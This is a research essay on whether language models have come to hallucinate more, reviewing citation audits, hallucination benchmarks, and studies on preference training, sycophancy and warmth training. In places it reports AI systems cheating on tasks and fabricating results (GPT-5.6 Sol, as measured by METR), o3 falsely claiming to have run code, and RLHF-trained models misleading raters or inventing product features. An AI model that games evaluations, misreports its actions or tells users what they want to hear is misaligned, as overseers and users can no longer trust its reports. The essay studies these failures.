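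A larger test gave much worse results for models from 2025. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* describes the GhostCite preprint, in which researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities had 13 models generate 375,440 citations in 40 fields of computer science. The share that did not exist ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, with Claude 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. GPT-5's figure is almost as high as GPT-3.5's in 2023, but the tasks differed. In GhostCite, the fabrication rate rose steeply for recent citations and reached 99% for those dated 2025, probably because many papers from that year were missing from the models' training data. A test that produces many recent citations will therefore give a much higher rate than one that lets a model pick well-known works. Some of the gap between GhostCite's results and those of Queen and Zou may come from the task, and some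 from progress between 2025 and late 2026.

### False references in published papers

Journals have been printing more invented references, even though the best models have almost stopped producing them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Throughout 2023 there were about 4 for every 10,000 papers. The rate began to climb quickly in mid-2024, reaching 51 by the end of 2025 and 57 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *The Lancet* published the results, and The Decoder summarises them in *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

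A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and the same biomedical archive. It conservatively estimates 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. The increase again starts in mid-2024, according to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*. A third team found a rising rate of fake references in half a million papers from 2023 to early 2026, as Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports.

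None of this shows that models have become more likely to invent a reference, because the number of false references in print also depends on how people use the models:

false references per paper = references taken from models × share of these that are fabricated × share that nobody catches + errors with other causes

Suppose models supply 1% of all references in one year and fabricate 20% of those. Two years later they supply 20% of all references and fabricate 5% of those. If nobody checks, false references rise from 2 to 10 in every thousand, even though the models' error rate has fallen by three-quarters.

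Worse models alone could not have produced the biomedical increase, which was more than twelvefold in Topaz's audit. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%, so even a rise to 100% would multiply GPT-3.5's rate by only 1.8 and GPT-4's by less than six. Unless the increase has a cause unrelated to models, authors must have taken more references from models, or authors and editors must have become much worse at catching false ones.

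Wider use of language models is the most likely explanation for the rise in false citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, false citations are most common in fields that took up AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggests that a model helped to write them. Small teams and early-career researchers also produce more of them. According to UA.News, Topaz thinks that false references have increased because more people use language models, including older ones. Publication delays also increase the share of false references that come from older models. A biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so a false reference in a paper from early 2026 probably came from a model available in 2025.

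Checks remove few of the false references. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app he was using to polish one of his papers had inserted a fake citation, which passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it. ERR Novaator reports that 79% of non-existent references on the preprint server arXiv get past the moderators, and that 85% of those in the bioRxiv preprints the researchers followed remained in the journal version.

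Some false references have nothing to do with a model's error rate. Topaz and his colleagues could not rule out that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, or changes in how databases index articles contributed to the increase. GhostCite also checked 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security. The share with an invalid citation stayed between 0.8% and 1% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.6% in 2025. ChatGPT did not exist for much of the earlier period, so part of the earlier share must be ordinary human error. One faulty title, for a paper called AugMix, turned up in 16 papers. This suggests that authors copy entries from each other's reference lists, so a single error by a person or a model can be counted many times.

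The audits agree more closely on when the rise happened than on how large it was. Topaz's figures imply one fabricated reference in 24,000. The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 implies at least one in 760, even if all 111 million references came from that year. The second audit includes computer science and the social sciences, where false references are especially common, but it is not clear whether that explains a thirtyfold difference. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and inspected the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed a non-existent reference in 65 of them and extrapolated to more than 110,000 affected publications that year, according to El Comercio's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían contener citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial*. That is about 1.6% of all publications, whereas Topaz's rate for the end of 2025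 implies 0.5% at most.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model can also cite a real paper for something the paper does not say. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, says this is the main error left in academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. In his test of 100 references, these tools almost never invented one, because they retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code rather than the model.

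*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. A judge model then picks out claims, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim.

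The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. It resembles the error rate per attempt, since responses without checkable claims don't affect it. For programming, however, Fan and colleagues count the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command, so their average across the four subjects combines two kinds of rate.

The table shows results for some of the models, in percent.

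| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 47 | 87 | 84 | 41 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

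GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5 in all four subjects, with and without reasoning. The paper makes no other comparison between generations, so this result can't establish a trend across developers. On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting was almost as likely as GPT-5 to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

Larger models also did better. The average rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. So comparing a small new model with a large old one, as with o4-mini and o1, would be misleading here too.

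Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2, mostly by reducing bad references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus. The other hallucinations cite a real source for a claim it does not support. Their share of claims, calculated from the published rates, hardly changed for GPT-5.2 (47% without search and 46% with it) but fell from 45% to 23% for Opus. Fan and colleagues think the models differ because GPT more often retrieves research papers, many of them PDFs that the models cannot open from a search link, while Claude relies more on encyclopaedic sources. Tests that only check whether references exist, such as Walters and Wilder's, miss claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

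The judge is less reliable at deciding whether a source supports a claim than at deciding whether the source exists. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students on about 120 claims. It agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 93% of those decisions. The judge also normally receives no more than about 1,500 words of the text most relevant to a claim, so it could miss a supporting passage elsewhere in a long document. The absolute rates may therefore be too high, but the same judge graded every model.

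Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on the legal questions but not Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with reasoning turned off, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high, while Opus's stayed between 45% and 46% at every level. However, Opus cited 1,073 different references at high effort, compared with 734 at low effort, and made more claims that the judge could check. Multiplying its rates by the numbers of claims gives about 550 false claims at low effort and 650 at high effort, so readers can have more errors to find even when the rate is constant. The judge looked at no more than five claims per response, so the full responses may have contained many more false claims.

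On questions that required citations, models hallucinated more as the conversation went on. They later repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn, perhaps because the requests became narrower.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. Models tended to abstain when the work did not exist and to guess when it was real but little known. The researchers hypothesise that an obscure work leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but not enough to make it correct. This could help explain why hallucinations on niche subjects have outlasted fake citations in Queen and Zou's results, although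 the two studies use different questions.

### Summaries and supplied documents

Evidence that newer models do worse is strongest for grounded tasks, but most of it dates from 2025. Vectara, which develops AI search tools, runs a leaderboard ranking models by how closely their summaries keep to a supplied document. In May 2025 several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates up by double digits on earlier models from the same developers, according to TechRider.ro's *Halucinațiile AI devin din ce în ce mai grave*, which relays a *New Scientist* article. R1's rate was 14.3%. If the increase was in percentage points, its predecessor's rate was at most 4.3%.

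Rambler's *Какие нейросети врут чаще других?* explains that most of R1's errors were harmless. They were statements supported by general knowledge or reasoning but missing from the document, like the answer "Paris" in the Olympics example. Forrest Sheng Bao of Vectara said that reasoning and non-reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had almost identical hallucination rates, so not all reasoning models showed the increase. Vectara has since changed the leaderboard's test set, so the 2025 scores cannot be compared with current ones.

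In a *Royal Society Open Science* study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific papers for a subtler error, drawing broader conclusions than the original. One DeepSeek summary changed "was safe and could be performed successfully" into "is a safe and effective treatment option", which turned one study's result into a treatment recommendation. Model summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise, and newer models did so more than older ones, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the likelihood of an overgeneralised summary. Claude was an exception and did well on all the criteria.

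This is better evidence of a decline than R1's score, because an overgeneralised medical conclusion can mislead a reader even if every word sounds reasonable. But the study covered only four versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, two of Llama and one of DeepSeek. A single DeepSeek model cannot show a change over time, and Claude did not share the problem, so the evidence of a decline comes only from the ChatGPT and Llama models. All the models are now several generations old.

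*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against artificial worlds whose contents the testers know exactly. On its hardest grid-world settings, o3, whose PersonQA results started the debate about rising rates, had a lower average hallucination rate (15.5%) than GPT-5.5 (17.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (17.8%), both with reasoning on. These results don't establish that newer models have become worse, because the differences are small and GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 0% to 37.5% depending on the setting. The researchers also selected these settings because at least five models had done badly on them, which makes it harder to see progress elsewhere.

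CiteVQA tests whether models can answer questions about long PDFs and point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the answer. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 87 out of 100 for its answers alone but only 59 when the location also had to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest combined score, 76. Like the HalluHard results, these scores show that a correct answer with a real source may still send the reader to the wrong evidence, but they do not measure change over time.

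### Invented code and actions

In programming, a hallucination can be an instruction to install a package that does not exist or a call to a function that its package does not contain. Fan and colleagues give the example of `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible function name that the data-analysis package pandas lacks. Such calls were more common in their results than invented packages. As with citations, a package's name appears in many places online, while details of its contents often appear only in its documentation. The share of responses with at least one invention of this kind fell from 50% for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.2, and from 41% to 32% with reasoning on. This agrees with the weaker tendency to invent package names that Queen and Zou found across their 20 models.

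Models may also claim to have done something they have not. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that o3 had claimed to have run code when it had not. Such cases show that the behaviour exists, but to find out whether newer models do it more often, researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks and check their claims against a log of what they did.

The closest later evidence concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR, an independent organisation that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before, high enough to make the measurement useless. It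 estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

A model that exploits a flaw in a test to pass it has cheated, but it has hallucinated only if it also gives a false account of what it did. METR's comparison therefore suggests that one recent model cheated more than its predecessors, but does not show how often it invented actions or results.

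## Does training for user satisfaction make models fabricate?

One explanation for hallucination is preference training, which rewards a model for responses that people like. According to this explanation, people prefer answers that are confident, complete and agreeable. A reward model learns to imitate their judgments and gives such answers high scores. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model produce more of them, whether or not they are true. Each step has some experimental support, but most of the experiments measure how readily a model agrees with a user's mistake, which is a different failure from inventing a fact that nobody suggested.

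### Three versions of the claim

People who make this argument offer three different explanations. Some think raters want to reward the truth but cannot tell when a fluent answer is wrong. Others think users dislike "I don't know", even when it is the honest response. A third group blames companies, which want people to keep using their products and so may train models on signs of approval instead of accuracy.

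A simple calculation separates the first two versions. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to an answer that seems right and 0 to one they recognise as wrong. If the model's guess is right with probability p, and the rater catches a wrong answer with probability d, the guess earns on average

1 − d × (1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and raters give 0.4 points to an abstention and one point to any answer they don't catch as wrong. If they catch half of the wrong answers, a guess scores 0.6 on average, so training favours guessing. If they catch 90%, a guess scores only 0.28 and training favours abstention. Better fact-checking would solve the problem in this case. But if raters dislike abstentions and give them only 0.1 points, guessing scores higher even when raters catch every error, because it still averages 0.2. Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining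 create the same incentive without human raters, so a model that guesses may not have learned to do so from users.

The third version is about whose ratings are used in training. A company could pay careful raters to check facts but weaken their influence by adding ratings from ordinary users, who may not check anything.

### What people and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether human raters in Anthropic's data preferred responses that agreed with the user. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers used these comparisons to fit a statistical model, which predicted the rater's choice correctly 71% of the time. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest.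 No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably reflects more than a bias toward agreement, because each false response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. A short "I don't know" might score below a detailed wrong answer for the same reason.

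Crowdworkers who compared the false responses with the explained corrections usually chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not use the internet, and they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. Their errors therefore support the first version of the claim, that raters miss mistakes, more than the idea that people reward responses that flatter them.

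A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker preference for agreement. It graded both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Across three collections of human preferences, the two responses in a pair were most often equally agreeable. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

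The gap was often largest when the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters reward unjustified agreement evidently depends on who they are and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that training on data with many valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. They did not train models on the three collections, so this is a conjecture. Both studies focus on agreement and do not establish how often raters prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance.

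### What the training does to a model

Preference training can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people spent 150 hours judging whether a model's outputs were correct, and researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24% on a question-answering test and by 18% on a programming test. This strongly supports the first link in the chain, because raters who accept more errors will also reward more of them. But this rate measures people's mistakes, and a model could mislead more people without giving more wrong answers.

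Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. When they instead generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, those responses repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it.

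The best evidence that preference training can lead to fabrication comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the experiment, an AI assistant helps a shopper choose between three products. The shopper wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but sees only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way. They ran 1,200 scenarios under each condition. The table shows what Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, told shoppers before and after RLHF, in percent.

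| What the assistant knew | Said the feature was present (before → after) | Said it was unknown (before → after) | Said it was absent (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| No information | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

When the model had no information about the feature, it said so 62% of the time before RLHF and only 10% afterwards. After RLHF, it usually claimed that the product had the feature, which was a fabrication because neither the shopper nor the product data supported the claim. Unsupported claims that the feature was absent became rarer, so the training had specifically encouraged the answer a shopper would welcome, rather than guessing in general. A question about somebody's date of birth has no answer that is welcome in this way. A general preference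 for answers over abstentions could still matter there, but this experiment cannot separate it from a preference for good news.

Liang and colleagues also examined whether the model had lost track of the truth or had only stopped reporting it. They used multiple-choice questions to obtain the probability that the model assigned to a statement, and compared this with what it told the user. Their Bullshit Index is

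BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and the model's explicit claim, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's own estimates, or consistently contradict them. An index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model did not become much more confused about the truth, but became less committed to reporting it.

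Unverified claims increased by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but by only 9.4% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of AI assistant and by 4.2% on political questions. The models were small, and the shopping task gave raters little chance of catching a false claim before they rated it. The experiment shows that training on uninformed approval can make a model fabricate, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much fabrication such training causes in commercial models, whose developers use a wider range of tasks and rewards.

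The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), which also tested a remedy. Standard RLHF, which collects ratings straight after the conversation, increased immediate satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to shoppers. *RLHS* also trained models on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. These models told shoppers when a product lacked a feature, and shoppers benefited more. Although the training covered only shopping, the models also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and HaluEval, a test of hallucination. Both methods used feedback on the model's responses, so the problem seems to be rating an answer before knowing whether it is true.

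Replacing human raters with a language model may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking criteria for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B using an AI judge with these criteria. Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. It was 37.9% with a neutral judge, so emphasising the values added only 2 points. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to favour agreement. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased unjustified agreement and others reduced it.

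### Models trained to be warm

Training can also reduce accuracy without rewarding user approval. In the *Nature* paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made five existing models friendlier: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT responses in 1,617 real conversations to add empathy and informal language while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses and compared it with the original model.

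The comparison covered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. On average, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for TruthfulQA, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the relative increase averaged about 60%.

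The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, and sometimes a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The next table shows how much more often the warm models erred than the originals under different conditions.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
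| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Remarks expressing sadness had a larger effect than any others, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for unmodified questions is below that range, and even the averages for the worst conditions are near the bottom of it. The higher figures presumably come from particular models and conditions.

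Several controls make it unlikely that just any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. In the most important one, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may have differed in more than warmth, but fine-tuning on these conversations cannot alone explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

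Shorter answers do not explain the increase either. The warm models wrote about 734 characters per response, down from 877, but the increase was still 7 points after adjusting for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. In most of the models, the training evidently left knowledge intact but made its use in open-ended answers less reliable. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without training, also reduced accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

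The 4.9-point rise in errors on TriviaQA is the smallest result but the most relevant to fabrication. Those questions contained no false belief or emotion, so the warm models gave more wrong answers even when there was nothing to agree with. However, except on the disinformation questions, Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from the scoring, including responses in which a model said it lacked the knowledge. The result is therefore close to an error rate per attempt. It would rise if the warm models either made mistakes on questions the original models had answered correctly or attempted hard questions on which the originals had abstained.

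The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of preference training, so neither raters nor a reward model scored responses during this training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might reduce accuracy. People may often soften the truth to be kind, so models trained on human conversation learn to do the same when they are warm. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the original models' preference training, and the new fine-tuning amplified what the models had already learned. Only the second explanation involves user satisfaction.

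### Engagement and the cost of saying "I don't know"

The third version of the claim needs evidence that companies gain from responses that please users. Some comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues that *Science* published in 2026. In one study, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a model's response to it, and in another, they discussed a conflict of their own with a model. In both, people who received sycophantic responses rated the responses higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again than people who received less agreeable responses. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

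A company that trains on ratings or return visits could therefore make its model more sycophantic without intending to. But users who say they intend to return may not do so, and they can seldom look up the right answer to a quarrel. They might react differently to flattery about a relationship than to a false date that embarrasses them at work.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of concerns about sycophancy. The update had used thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that changes to a chatbot's personality can interact with users' preferences in complex ways. It shows that a sycophantic model can reach the public despite a developer's tests, and that companies do not always keep whatever pleases users in the short term. But the concern was about flattery and agreement, so the episode is not evidence that the update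 made GPT-4o invent more facts.

In an essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that OpenAI's proposal to have models answer only when they are confident enough would be bad for business. The essay also appeared in Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. According to Briefly's summary, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing predicts that users would soon become frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance in even 30% of cases. He also argues that checking confidence takes more computing power than guessing, and that falling prices would not remove this difference. In the version published by Stuff, he concludes that hallucinations will persist until the business incentives change.

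Xing's 30% is a prediction about users, not a measurement of their behavior. Some companies have released models that often abstain on difficult tests. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about a third of the AA-Omniscience questions. But people also ask chatbots many easier things, such as how to word an email, on which the same models would seldom need to abstain. A company can therefore reduce wrong answers on obscure facts without its model saying "I don't know" to 30% of everything users ask.

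Xing's argument is more convincing for products where a wrong answer does the user little harm and another chatbot is easy to try. A law firm or hospital that has to check every answer might pay more for a model that abstains. Developers have an incentive to please users, but it does not lead all of them to favor answering over abstaining.

### From agreement to invention

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis concerns sycophancy, and a sycophantic error usually depends on a cue from the user. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023 with such cues. When a user suggested a wrong answer and said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions, in some cases after giving a correct answer with high confidence. In these cases the model could produce the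 correct answer but retracted it or didn't give it. A model that invents a title for an obscure dissertation, by contrast, may be unable to produce the correct one.

The remedies differ too. A developer could reduce the first kind of error by training a model to keep a correct answer under pressure. This training would not help with obscure facts, and might do harm if the model learned to defend guesses as firmly as knowledge. For obscure facts, the model has to detect when it lacks the answer and say so.

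Agreement also depends on what is in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question and found that, without any retraining, unjustified agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Although the profile barely affected Opus 4.6, the model answered a third of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. This is only one model, but the result is what we would expect if resisting a user's opinion and recognising the limits of one's knowledge were separate skills.

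Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment avoids this objection, because its models invented features that no user had claimed to see. The fall in admitted ignorance also resembles the apparent drop in abstention from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. But any training that rewards answering more than abstaining could produce such a drop, even if it involves no human approval, so the resemblance does not identify the cause.

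Timing is another difficulty for this explanation, because developers were already using preference training in 2023, including for every assistant that Sharma and colleagues tested. Preference training could explain the rise from o1 to o3 only if OpenAI used more of it on o3, or used a reward that penalized guesses less. None of these experiments compares the training of the two models.

Sycophancy trends are also mixed. Praise that follows a user's preferences has grown, but newer models are much less likely to give up a correct answer when challenged. If a single pressure to please users were becoming stronger and driving hallucination, we would expect both forms of sycophancy to increase. The user-satisfaction hypothesis can still explain why a model fabricates, but there is little direct evidence that it explains the 2025 results.

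### A possible link inside the model

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects fabrication and agreement by studying neurons, the small computing units that make up a neural network. The researchers searched for neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. They asked six models TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then calculated each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. A statistical method that discards most candidates selected the neurons that best distinguished false answers from true ones. These H-neurons made up less than 0.1% of the total.

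Gao and colleagues could tell true from false answers on TriviaQA with 70% to 84% accuracy using only the activity of the H-neurons, compared with 56% to 68% using the same number of random neurons. The method also worked on biomedical questions, with 66% to 76% accuracy. Results varied more on questions about invented things, where accuracy reached 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but was 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, lower than with random neurons.

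The researchers then strengthened or weakened the H-neurons while the models were running. Strengthening them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to follow misleading text, to give in when a user challenged a correct answer, and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, inventing an answer and agreeing with a false belief are related, because both give users what they appear to want. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, however, sycophancy first rose and then fell as the researchers strengthened the neurons.

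Later work casts doubt on how general the mechanism is. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five small models in six areas, including law, finance and computer security. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.783 within an area but only 0.563 when they applied the neurons from one area to another, which suggests that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also notes that the selection method picks from groups of neurons that are active together, so the chosen ones may only represent a larger group. Three neurons did recur across datasets or models, which suggests that their selection wasn't just chance.

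Gao and colleagues' results on the origin of H-neurons pose a problem for the user-satisfaction hypothesis. They applied the detectors they had built for the finished assistants to the corresponding base models, and all six predicted hallucination better than chance. For the Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA exceeded 0.86. Post-training had also changed these neurons' connections less than those of most other neurons. Base models have not been trained on user preferences, so preference training cannot have created the signal. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the first stage of training, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true.

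This does not fully rule out preference training as a cause. A neuron that predicts errors in a base model does not necessarily make that model compliant, since a base model only continues text and is not trained to satisfy users. Post-training could also make the neurons more active by changing the signals they receive from other parts of the network, even if their own connections stay the same. If training for user satisfaction is an important cause of fabrication, H-neurons should become more active on the same unanswerable questions after preference training, and weakening them should make the model abstain again on some of the questions it had started to answer.

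## Does grading by accuracy teach models to guess?

Base models hallucinate before any user has rated their responses, so the errors cannot begin with training for user satisfaction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI preprint from September 2025, argues that learning to imitate text makes a base model produce falsehoods. It argues that post-training then fails to remove them because, on most tests, a guess might earn a point and an abstention never does. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI wrote the preprint with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, and Kalai and colleagues revised it for *Nature* in 2026.

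### Why base models make errors

The proof in OpenAI's preprint shows that a base model that fits its training text well should still produce some kinds of error, even if the text contains none. A base model could avoid errors by repeating its training text word for word, or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then not be a good model of language, which is the goal of the first stage of training.

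The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this mixture: a statement counts as valid if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

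error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is far smaller than the number of errors for facts such as dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

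The model can make two kinds of sorting mistake, and both lead to errors in what it writes. If it gives a false statement a high probability, it will sometimes produce that statement. If it gives a true statement too low a probability, the remaining probability goes to other statements, most of which are false. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the mixture. Training tends to keep δ small, since a model that produced its highly rated statements too often or too rarely could improve its fit by rescaling their probabilities.

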